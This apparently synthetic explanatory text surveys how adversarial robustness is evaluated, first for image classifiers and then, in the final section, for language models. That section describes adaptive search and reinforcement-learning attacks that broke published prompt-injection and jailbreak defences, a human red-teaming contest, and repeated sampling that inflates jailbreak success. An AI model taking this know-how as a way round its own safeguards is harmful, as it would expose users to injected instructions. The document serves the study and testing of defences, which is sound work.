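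Tuning an attack on separate images keeps lucky settings from inflating its test results, but the attack still has an advantage if its rival was tuned less. Mura and colleagues tuned on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 1,000. However, FMN had 32 trials for each of 12 configurations, or 384 per model, while APGD ran with its standard settings. This comparison is reasonable for someone deciding which tool to use, since APGD's developers intended it to work without tuning, but it is weaker evidence that FMN is the better algorithm.

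The number of configurations tested also affects the result. The best of the three tuned versions of FMN beat the better of two APGD runs on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, in one case by a single image. The version that ranked first during tuning beat APGD on only four of the nine and tied on one. An evaluator looking for failures can run all three versions, but only the top-ranked version's result shows how one attack chosen in advance would have done. On ImageNet, the top-ranked version beat APGD on all three models.

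Unequal tuning can also distort comparisons between defences. If researchers search at length for the best attack settings against one defence but use default settings against another, the second may look stronger only because the attack on it was not tuned.

### Searching over whole attacks

An adaptive attack often needs more than new numbers. The evaluator may have to change the loss, average over random draws or bypass part of the defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, collected such techniques from earlier attacks and wrote a program, Adaptive AutoAttack or A3, that combines them. Its search space contains:

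- eight attack algorithms, with their settings, optional restarts and optional averaging over random draws
- five losses, computed from logits or probabilities, which can aim at a particular wrong class or any wrong class
- changes that make the network easier to attack, either by removing a layer or by using a smooth approximation of it when computing gradients

A3 uses the changed network only to produce candidate images. It counts a success only if the image also fools the original defence.

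A3 first chooses the changes to the network by trying each possibility with APGD. It then tests 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, using earlier results to propose promising ones. It tests the best 16 on 200 images and the best four of those on 400, and keeps the best one. This takes 6,400 + 3,200 + 1,600 = 11,200 attacks on single images, compared with 640,000 if all 64 candidates ran on 10,000 images. A3 then sets aside the images on which this attack succeeds and searches for a second attack on the rest, then a third.

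A3 limits attacks to between 0.5 and 3 seconds per image, depending on the model, which excludes slow attacks. On one defence with masked gradients, A3 left 63.56% accuracy under the usual limit, slightly below AutoAttack's 64.91%. With 30 seconds per image, it found an attack that left 17.70%, but that attack took 38 hours to run.

Yao and colleagues compared A3 with AutoAttack on 24 defences. On ten of them, including the one that needed the 30-second limit, A3 found adversarial examples for an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of images. The 50.8% came from a special run in which A3 could use eight attacks in sequence. With the usual three, the gain on that defence was 38.1 percentage points.

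On most of the other 14 defences, A3 did about as well as AutoAttack, and its final attack typically ran twice as fast. But when the time A3 spent searching for that attack is included, A3 took longer than AutoAttack on all 24 defences.

The gains came mostly from defences that add something unusual to the model, such as a detector, random changes to the input or a layer that hides gradients. On five leading models that used improved forms of adversarial training, A3 changed the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points. The attacks it found there were all variations of APGD, which AutoAttack already contains. The small change could mean that AutoAttack had already found nearly all the adversarial examples, or that both programs lack a technique that would find more.

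### Choosing an ensemble

Choosing which attacks to combine is hard even when the list of attacks is fixed. Suppose an evaluator knows which of six images each attack breaks and can run at most 200 iterations per image.

| Attack | Iterations | Images broken |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 100 | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 100 | 3, 4, 6 |

A is the best single attack, but combining it with either B or C breaks only five images, while B and C together break all six. With many attacks, the evaluator may have to compare a huge number of combinations.

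*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) points out that this problem is NP-hard. We can show this with the set cover problem from the earlier proof. Suppose each set contains the images that one attack breaks, and every attack takes the same amount of compute. A program that always found the best ensemble of a given size could then find the smallest cover by trying sizes one, two, three and so on until the ensemble broke every image. The problem remains NP-hard even if the evaluator has already run every attack and stored the results.

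Their method, AutoAE, builds an ensemble greedily. At each stage, it considers every pairing of an attack with a number of iterations, and adds the one that breaks the most new images per iteration. In the example, it would choose A and then B or C, breaking five images. Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same total number of iterations. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never breaks more new images when added to an ensemble than when added to only part of it.

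The guarantee covers only ensembles built from the listed attacks, and only the model and images used to build them. The NP-hardness also matters little when the list is short. In ℓ∞, AutoAE chose from five attacks, each with eight possible iteration counts. If no attack appears twice, there are 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations, which a computer could check using stored results.

Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and two fairly weak adversarially trained models. They ran both ensembles, without further tuning, on 45 leading defences. The ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack and an earlier automatically built attack in all but one case, and set a new lowest robust accuracy for 29 defences. Using training images to build the ensembles avoids tuning on test images, but the gains were small. On the first ten ℓ∞ defences listed, AutoAE's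 ensemble gave a robust accuracy 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, a difference of at most nine images in 10,000.

### Attacks outside the search space

An automatic search can find only attacks that are in its search space. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that A3's space is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds of attack. A3 reduced the accuracy of *Turning a Weakness into a Strength*, the defence that is meant to detect adversarial examples, to 3.07%, while an attack designed by Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0%. A3's attack was a relatively weak form of PGD. It got past the detector because it did not make the model overconfident.

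A program can sometimes find a good attack without having every technique that people used against the same defence. Yao and colleagues removed NES, the method that had broken k-winners-take-all, from the search space, and A3 still found an attack that left 2.31% accuracy. For another defence with a detector, the developers had designed an adaptive attack that left 31.6% accuracy when combined with black-box attacks. A3 lacked some parts of that attack but chose a loss with a similar aim. It left 39.54% accuracy with three attacks and 26.87% with eight. Researchers can also add each new technique to the search space so that later searches can use it on other defences.

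Language-model agents can write new code, so a fixed list of parts does not limit them in the same way. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to attack most defences against adversarial examples had been for a person to write and run code for the particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) measured how often agents could do this on their own. One agent broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of real ones. A stronger language model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Later models may do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents designed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, but this does not show how well agents can attack image classifiers.

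## Testing a defence against a broad range of attacks

No program can search every possible attack, so an evaluator can run many attacks that work in different ways and hope that one succeeds where the others fail. The evaluator's result depends on which attacks they include and how they combine the scores.

### Combining the scores

Suppose we test a defence on ten images. Attack A makes the model misclassify images 1 to 4, which leaves 60% accuracy, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 7, which leaves 50%. Together they cover images 1 to 7, which leaves 30%.

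Let c(i, a) be 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. An evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Figure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average over attacks | meanₐ meanᵢ c(i, a) | 55% |
| Strongest single attack | minₐ meanᵢ c(i, a) | 50% |
| Worst case per input | meanᵢ minₐ c(i, a) | 30% |

No figure in this table can be higher than the one above it, whatever the attacks. The worst case per input is the right measure for security, because an attacker who fails with attack A can try attack B on the same image. To calculate it, an evaluator has to record the result of each attack on every image. If accuracy is 60% under A and 50% under B, the combined accuracy could be as low as 10%, if the two attacks break entirely different images, or as high as 50%, if B breaks every image that A does.

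A defence's average score over many attacks measures how well it resists an attacker who picks one attack at random and gives up if it fails. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) objects to the use of this average in DEEPSEC, a platform that compared many attacks and defences. DEEPSEC averaged over norms as well as attacks. A score of 60% meant that an attacker would fail 60% of the time if they first picked a norm at random (ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%) and then picked a random attack for that norm. Earlier attacks had already shown that the defence with the highest average on CIFAR-10 was weaker than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

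Averages make more sense when no attacker is choosing the most damaging fault. For this reason, the public ranking of robust models described in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) averages accuracy over common image corruptions, such as noise, but takes the worst case for each input over a set of attacks.

The attacks also have to run on the same images. DEEPSEC reported a 39% success rate for a one-step attack on an adversarially trained model and 16.3% for its iterative version, which is normally much stronger. But the 39% came from only the 134 images on which the one-step attack had fooled an undefended model, while the 16.3% came from 1,000 images. So the one-step attack broke about 52 images and the iterative attack broke 163.

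Using many attacks doesn't make up for using them badly. DEEPSEC created its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then tested the defended models on them, so none of its attacks used the gradients of the defence under test. Carlini notes that most of the defences DEEPSEC called "more or less" effective had no robustness against the best known attacks.

### Building attacks from parts

Commonly used attacks are a small sample of those an evaluator could build from the same components. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023) split eight known attacks into components and recombined them. They call the component that chooses a direction the surface, and the one that moves the input the traveler.

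| Part | Component | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss | Cross-entropy, DLR, the CW attack's loss, or simply the correct class's logit | 4 |
| Surface | Saliency map | Two kinds, or none | 3 |
| Surface | Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 3 |
| Traveler | Random starting point | Yes or no | 2 |
| Traveler | Change of variables | Yes or no | 2 |
| Traveler | Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, or the ones from APGD and FAB | 4 |

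Multiplying the options gives 576 attacks, of which 568 were new.

At each iteration, the surface computes how each input number affects the loss, and a saliency map then adjusts these values. One of the two maps keeps only the input numbers that push the correct class's score and the combined scores of the other classes in opposite directions. The norm determines what form the step takes. In ℓ0, the attack changes only the most influential number. The optimiser then moves the input. With the change of variables, it adjusts a number w instead of the pixel value and sets the pixel to ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1.

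Sheatsley and colleagues count computing time as part of an attack's budget:

budget used = size of the change + θ × time taken.

An attacker with plenty of computing power has θ = 0, while one in a hurry might have θ = 2. Each attack has a curve showing the model's accuracy at each budget. The Pareto Ensemble Attack is an imaginary attack that matches the lowest of these curves at every budget. A real attack's score is the area between its curve and the Pareto Ensemble Attack's, and a smaller area is better. The figures below are invented.

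| Budget | Accuracy under P | Accuracy under Q | Pareto Ensemble Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

P is 20 points above the envelope at the smallest budget, 0.1, and on it at the two larger budgets. Q is on the envelope at 0.1 but 5 and 40 points above it at the larger budgets. P therefore ranks higher overall, although Q is the better choice for an attacker with a budget of 0.1.

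No single attack in the set can do better than the envelope, but several attacks together can. At each budget, the envelope uses one attack for the whole test set, so in the example with ten images it would give 50% rather than 30%. AttackBench's optimality score avoids this by taking the best known result for each image.

Sheatsley and colleagues tested the attacks on seven datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, a set of clothing images, and four datasets on phishing sites, malware and network intrusions. They used ordinary and adversarially trained models. None of the 576 attacks was best in every test. On an ordinary MNIST model, with changes measured in ℓ2, the best new combination brought accuracy below 1% with half the budget CW needed. DeepFool and FAB lowered accuracy steeply with tiny changes but never quite brought it down to 1%, so both would count as failures in a ranking based on that threshold.

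Rankings also changed from one setting to another. The ranking on CIFAR-10 did not help predict the rankings on the other datasets. On MNIST in ℓ2, with time ignored, the ten best attacks against the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 against the adversarially trained one. Here, an evaluator would have done better to choose attacks at random than by their record on undefended models.

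To find out which components mattered, Sheatsley and colleagues ran 1,690 statistical comparisons on ordinary models, testing, for example, whether one loss beats another on a particular dataset. About nine in ten were significant. The change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 significant comparisons involving it. Adam did better in half of the 503 comparisons between optimisers, more than any other optimiser, and using no saliency map was better in 131 of 187. A random starting point helped in 51 of 83, but it was a poor choice in ℓ0, where changing many pixels at the start uses up most of the budget.

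These counts overstate the evidence, because the same attack runs appear in many of the comparisons. The study also tested only one defence, adversarial training with PGD. On CIFAR-10 models trained this way, the cross-entropy loss beat the DLR loss in 96% of paired comparisons, but on ordinary models it won only about half. Croce and Hein had found DLR better on average across 43 defences, some of which masked their gradients. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy did well because the models were trained with the same loss. If so, the result may not apply to other defences.

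### Several threat models at once

Testing a defence in a new norm goes beyond what its developers claimed, so Carlini asks evaluators to say so. But a real attacker can use attacks outside that claim. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, give the example of advertisers who alter an advert's pixels to get past ad blockers trained on earlier adverts.

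Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 ImageNet classes. They trained each model against one of eight attacks and tested it against all eight. The attacks were ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, an image warp called elastic, changes to a JPEG file's compressed data, and three overlays: fog, snow and a striped noise called Gabor. An attacker optimises the overlays, for example by choosing the brightness of each snowflake.

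To compare attacks of different difficulty, they divide a model's accuracy by the accuracy that a specialist can reach:

score = 100 × Σₖ accuracy(εₖ) / Σₖ specialist accuracy(εₖ).

The sums cover six sizes of change. The specialist accuracy at each size is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the attack achieved. A score near 100 therefore means the model does about as well as one trained against that attack.

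The table gives results for models trained on ℓ∞ changes of increasing size, measured on a scale from 0 to 255. The last column averages the results for the six attacks other than ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

| Training ε | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average of six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
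| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Robustness in ℓ∞ carried over to ℓ2 at first but stopped as the training ε grew. When ε rose from 4 to 32, the ℓ∞ score rose by 16 points while the ℓ2 score fell by almost 32, so a developer who tested only in ℓ∞ would have seen an improvement. Lower clean accuracy explains part of the fall in ℓ2, but clean accuracy dropped by only 13 points.

*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) recommends testing a defence against changes of a wide range of sizes, because a model trained against ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist small elastic changes but not large ones.

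Training against more than one attack helped little against the others. Models trained against both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ averaged at most 50.9 on the six other attacks, compared with 50.7 for models trained against ℓ2 alone, and took twice as much computation to train.

In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper with 19 attacks, 18 of them new. The main score is now a model's plain accuracy averaged over eight attacks, each at a fixed strength. Of two ResNet-50 models, the one trained against ℓ∞ attacks was more robust to ℓ∞ attacks than the one trained against ℓ2 attacks (38.9% versus 34.1%) but had a lower average over the eight attacks (10.0% versus 13.9%).

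This score takes the worst case within each type of attack and averages the results across types. It suits a developer who doesn't know which type to expect, but it can hide a complete failure against one type. ConvNeXt-V2, a large network with no adversarial training, averaged 19.2%, almost twice the score of the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ attacks. It kept 39.1% accuracy against elastic changes but 0.0% against JPEG ones, so an attacker who knew to use JPEG changes could make it misclassify every image.

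In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) measured how far the two kinds of score can differ. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 defences against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, or 2,880 evaluations in all. The attacks included changes bounded in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, colour shifts, and small movements of pixels. They also divided each defence's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a small network trained on exactly that attack.

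The best average score was 67.76, so the leading defence kept about two thirds of the specialists' accuracy. The best worst-case score was 3.30, and every defence did worse than random guessing against at least one attack. Dai and colleagues base the worst-case score on the single attack that does the most damage across the whole test set, so an attacker who could choose a different attack for each image would do at least as well, and probably better.

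Different defences also ranked first on the two scores. The model with the best average score was trained in all three norms with extra data, and its clean accuracy was 88.87%. The model with the best worst-case score was trained on changes limited by a measure of how similar two images look, and its clean accuracy was 72.47%. Extra data may matter as much for the average score as the choice of norms. A model trained only in ℓ2, with a million synthetic images, averaged 65.44, while the three-norm method without extra data averaged 63.54.

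### RobustBench and the single standard figure

The main RobustBench rankings use a narrow test instead, scoring every model only by its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10 the budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2, and for ImageNet it is 4/255 in ℓ∞.

Croce and colleagues created RobustBench as a common standard because more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared and readers often could not tell which defences worked. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied on outside researchers to submit attacks, but too few did. RobustBench's maintainers instead run the same attacks on every model that developers share with them.

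No single procedure can work on every defence, so RobustBench limits which defences it accepts. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices, and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that most such defences only make gradient attacks harder, and that no standard test works reliably on them. They acknowledge that these limits could bias the ranking, and say they will lift them if such a test appears. MultiRobustBench excludes the same three kinds of model, so it does not run its broad set of attacks on them either.

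AutoAttack can still fail on a model that meets the rules. The software therefore prints a warning if its black-box attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the white-box attacks reached, since this suggests masked gradients. In the 2021 version of the ranking, only k-winners-take-all had triggered the warning. Running the black-box attack 30 times instead of once lowered that defence's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outside researchers, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

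For the leading models, the extra attacks made almost no difference. In the 2021 ranking, the top CIFAR-10 entry in ℓ∞ had 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its lowest known accuracy was 66.56%. This close agreement suggests that the figure is reliable for this norm and budget, though the extra attacks were also gradient-based and could share a weakness with AutoAttack.

A standard figure does not measure robustness under other threat models. The training method behind that top entry ranked only seventh on MultiRobustBench's average when its developers used it for ℓ∞ robustness, and second when they used it for ℓ2. The two benchmarks may have tested networks of different sizes, so this comparison is only approximate. Croce and colleagues themselves warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use.

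### Measuring the time to failure

A broad test can also record how long each attack takes. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, uses survival analysis, a branch of statistics that deals with how long something lasts before it fails, and counts a successful attack as the failure. The resulting measure, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH), relates survival under attack to training time and is meant to help developers reject vulnerable designs early.

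Survival analysis in general estimates the function

S(t) = P(T > t),

where T is the time until failure. Its main advantage is that it can use runs that ended without a failure. Suppose an evaluator attacks five images. The attack succeeds on three of them, after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. The evaluator stops the other two runs after 30 and 60 seconds, before either has succeeded.

| Time | Images still under attack | Successes | Estimated survival |
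|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 s | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 s | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The method uses the run that stopped at 30 seconds up to that point and then drops it. Counting that run as a survivor would give a final survival rate of 40%, and leaving it out entirely would give 25%. More complex survival models can include the type of attack and its settings as predictors, which lets an evaluator combine results from many attacks.

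Comparing a model's survival time with its training time shows roughly how much computing the attacker needs relative to the developer. If a model takes ten hours to train and ten seconds to break on the same machine, its developer has used 3,600 times as much computing time as the attacker. Meyers reports that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which gives them an advantage over defenders. The NP-hardness proofs are consistent with this because they concern the hardest networks and attacks that always find an adversarial example if one exists.

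However, time is an awkward measure of robustness. A slow model will last longer under attack than a fast one that makes the same decisions, and a faster processor shortens survival time without changing the model. Predictions beyond the longest run are also risky, because an image with no adversarial example within the perturbation budget will never fail.

### The costs of breadth

Every added attack takes computation. Dai and colleagues ran only two of AutoAttack's four attacks for the three norms, because each model needed 60 such evaluations, and they limited their ranking to CIFAR-10 because large networks and ImageNet would have taken too much computation. Averaging over attacks requires running every attack on every image. Finding the worst case for each image takes less computation, because the evaluator can skip images on which an earlier attack has succeeded.

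Some of that computation is redundant. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random starting point, and on an ordinary MNIST model Sheatsley and colleagues found that the two needed almost the same ℓ∞ budget, 0.28 and 0.29, to bring accuracy below 1%. Running both takes longer and barely changes the worst-case result, but it can distort an average. If one attack leaves 60% accuracy and another leaves 0%, the average is 30%. Adding a near-copy of the first raises the average to 40%, although the model is no more robust.

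The choice of attacks can affect whether a change to a defence looks like progress. When Dai and colleagues trained a model for longer, its average score generally rose but its worst-case score fell. The fall came entirely from elastic attacks. The worst-case score rose on every other type, so longer training would have looked better on both measures in a benchmark without elastic attacks. Nobody has a complete list of the changes that leave an image's meaning intact, so any benchmark's worst case is only the worst of the attacks its designers thought to include.

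Once a set of attacks is public, developers can train against it. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, the best score on each individual attack was above 80 and often above 90, but no adversarially trained model they report averaged more than 50.9 on the six unforeseen attacks. They therefore ask developers not to train on those six. Kaufmann and colleagues set the same rule for eight of their attacks and provide the other eleven for tuning. A fixed procedure such as AutoAttack has a similar weakness, because a developer can adjust a defence until that set of attacks fails. This is one reason RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders.

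## The same problem in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model comply anyway. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in something the model reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against that user.

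*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (October 2025), argues that evaluators of language models have repeated the mistakes that once made weak image defences look robust. Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a general-purpose attack given little computing power, and report an attack success rate near zero.

### What changes when the input is text

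An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, but has to replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Small changes in wording can also have large and unpredictable effects, so a gradient is a poor predictor of what a replacement will do.

Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable. The best-known one, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to suggest token replacements and then tests them on the model. In its standard form, it makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries in total, to choose about 20 tokens.

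Attacks on language models also have no agreed perturbation budget. A jailbreak can be any text of any length, so an evaluator can't report the smallest change that works or check that a larger budget gives a higher success rate. Evaluators can mainly vary only the effort, which they measure in attempts, queries or hours.

Success is also harder to establish. An image classifier's answer either matches the correct label or does not, but a language model's reply to a harmful request may be vague, wrong or only partly helpful. Evaluators rely on a judge, which can be a person, a simple rule or another model, to decide whether a reply counts as a success. For prompt injection, software can often check whether the model took a forbidden action, such as sending an email to the attacker, though these checks sometimes fail. Most language models' output is also partly random, so the same attack can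 fail once and succeed the next time.

### Twelve defences under stronger attacks

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. In every automated attack, a program repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the best attempts to make new proposals. In the search attack, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the program also retrained the model that wrote the proposals to get better at attacking the particular defence. They used GCG against only one defence.

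| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of the stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | At least 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | At least 96% for all three |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | At least 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
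| A hidden check the attacker is not meant to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, 95% for MELON |

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. For MetaSecAlign, for example, the reported rate on the AgentDojo benchmark was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures are not comparable across defences. They followed each defence's original test procedure where they could, so the models, tasks and definitions of success differ. They also chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence.

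The 12 defences also do not cover every approach. The researchers left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the model plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios, injected text could not have changed the plan, so the attack would certainly have failed. These defences suit a limited range of tasks, because an assistant often has to read something before it can decide what to do.

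### Why fixed prompts and small searches misled

AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles messages, travel bookings and office documents, and it includes a fixed attack template. The table compares the success rates of that template and the search attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Gemini, fixed | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
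| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who used it to test a defence on that model would have reported a perfect score whether or not the defence did anything. PromptGuard would have received that score, even though it made no difference to the search attack's success rate on the same model.

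On Gemini, the template did work against the undefended model, and PIGuard and MELON both cut its success rate to 0%. But the search attack still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 89% against MELON, so blocking the template didn't show that either defence was strong. Developers often train or tune a defence on published attacks, and it can block those without blocking new ones. RPO, for example, uses existing attacks to optimise the instructions it adds to the prompt.

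Part of PIGuard's apparent strength came from blocking ordinary work. Gemini completed 74% of AgentDojo's tasks without a defence and 39% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even their small advantage if someone adjusted them to raise fewer false alarms.

A search with a small budget can mislead in the same way as PGD with too few steps. The Data Sentinel defence immediately stopped the reinforcement-learning attack's first, simple proposals. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attack then improved quickly. An evaluator who stopped before that point would have seen only failures and no sign that more effort would help.

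Knowledge of the defence also affected the success rate. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs take the same action. On one model, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with a full description of it.

However, the successful searches were often short. Against Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort needed. Against GPT-5 Mini, the median was 58 queries with no defence and 38 with Prompt Sandwiching, even though the search succeeded less often with the defence.

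### More than 500 human attackers

Programs are far better than people at finding adversarial images, but people have so far been better at finding attacks on language models. Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for a simulated assistant to read and watched what it did, without knowing whether a defence was present. Between them, participants beat all 40 challenges.

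The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29, while the search attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the participants, because many of them attacked each scenario independently and the search ran only once. Three participants each attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

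The contest's results also depend heavily on what an evaluator counts. With the Protect AI detector and GPT-5, the success rate for individual submissions rounded to 0.0%, but every challenge had at least one successful submission, which is enough to beat it. The contest's own scoring was stricter because it also required the assistant to finish the user's task.

In 17 of the 30 published comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded against a model with a defence than against the same model without one. The defences probably did not help the attackers. Participants earned more points for shorter attacks, so many kept submitting new versions after they had won, and they may have put different amounts of effort into different challenges. The share of successful submissions therefore depends on how participants spent their time as well as on how strong the defence was.

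### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and each estimate must be accurate. The paper's example is a medical trial that compares survival after two years on a new drug with survival after three years on an old one. A larger trial would not make that comparison fair.

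Their main case is an earlier paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared GCG with a method called Generation Exploitation on a Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its tokens. It reached a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG. But it drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and kept the most promising one. The researchers generated only one reply per request for GCG, after its search finished.

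As with random restarts, if each of K independent replies succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. This is 0.98 for p = 0.01 and K = 392, so a method that works once in a hundred attempts would look almost certain to work. GCG also had an advantage, because it used a great many queries to prepare its one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 attempts, using versions of its text from different stages of the search.

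The average success rate for one attempt does not determine the rate for many. Suppose an evaluator tests ten requests under two settings.

| Setting | Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | At least one success in 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% for two requests, 0% for eight | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% for every request | 20% | Almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 replies per setting. On the larger Llama 2 chat model, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. But as the replies became more random, more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, and the success rate for 49 attempts rose. They conclude that the high rates came from combining random replies with many attempts, not from the settings alone.

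A complicated jailbreak should therefore beat the same number of plain requests. Chu and colleagues allowed each of 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts but sent the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its replies set high, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In the original evaluation, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is only approximate, but most of the jailbreaks had little or no visible advantage over asking repeatedly.

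Evaluators also use the term "success rate" for different measurements. Some develop an attack on the same requests they use to test it, while others test it on new ones. Some let the attacker use a different text for each request, which corresponds to the worst case per input on an image classifier. Others report the success rate of the best single text for all requests, which corresponds to the strongest single attack. Papers have used the label "Top-1" for both of these last two figures.

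### Errors by the judge

Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each have a true success rate of 0.5. The judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the error counts that these figures imply for 100 replies from each system.

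| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 50 | 50 |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 38 | 45 |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Correct decisions by the judge | 38 + 42 = 80 | 45 + 35 = 80 |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

For system A the judge mostly misses real successes, and for system B it mostly raises false alarms. System B looks less safe even though attacks succeed on it exactly as often. An evaluator who knew the error rates could recover the true rate:

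α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/(0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for B. But to make this correction, people must check a sample of replies from each system, because the judge's overall accuracy is not enough. Chouldechova and colleagues ask evaluators to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack method, which few studies do.

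Such errors have changed published rankings. In one study that they cite, a rule-based judge gave a jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, which made Haiku appear weaker instead of Sonnet. The study's developers had also noticed that both of their judges often labelled safe responses from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

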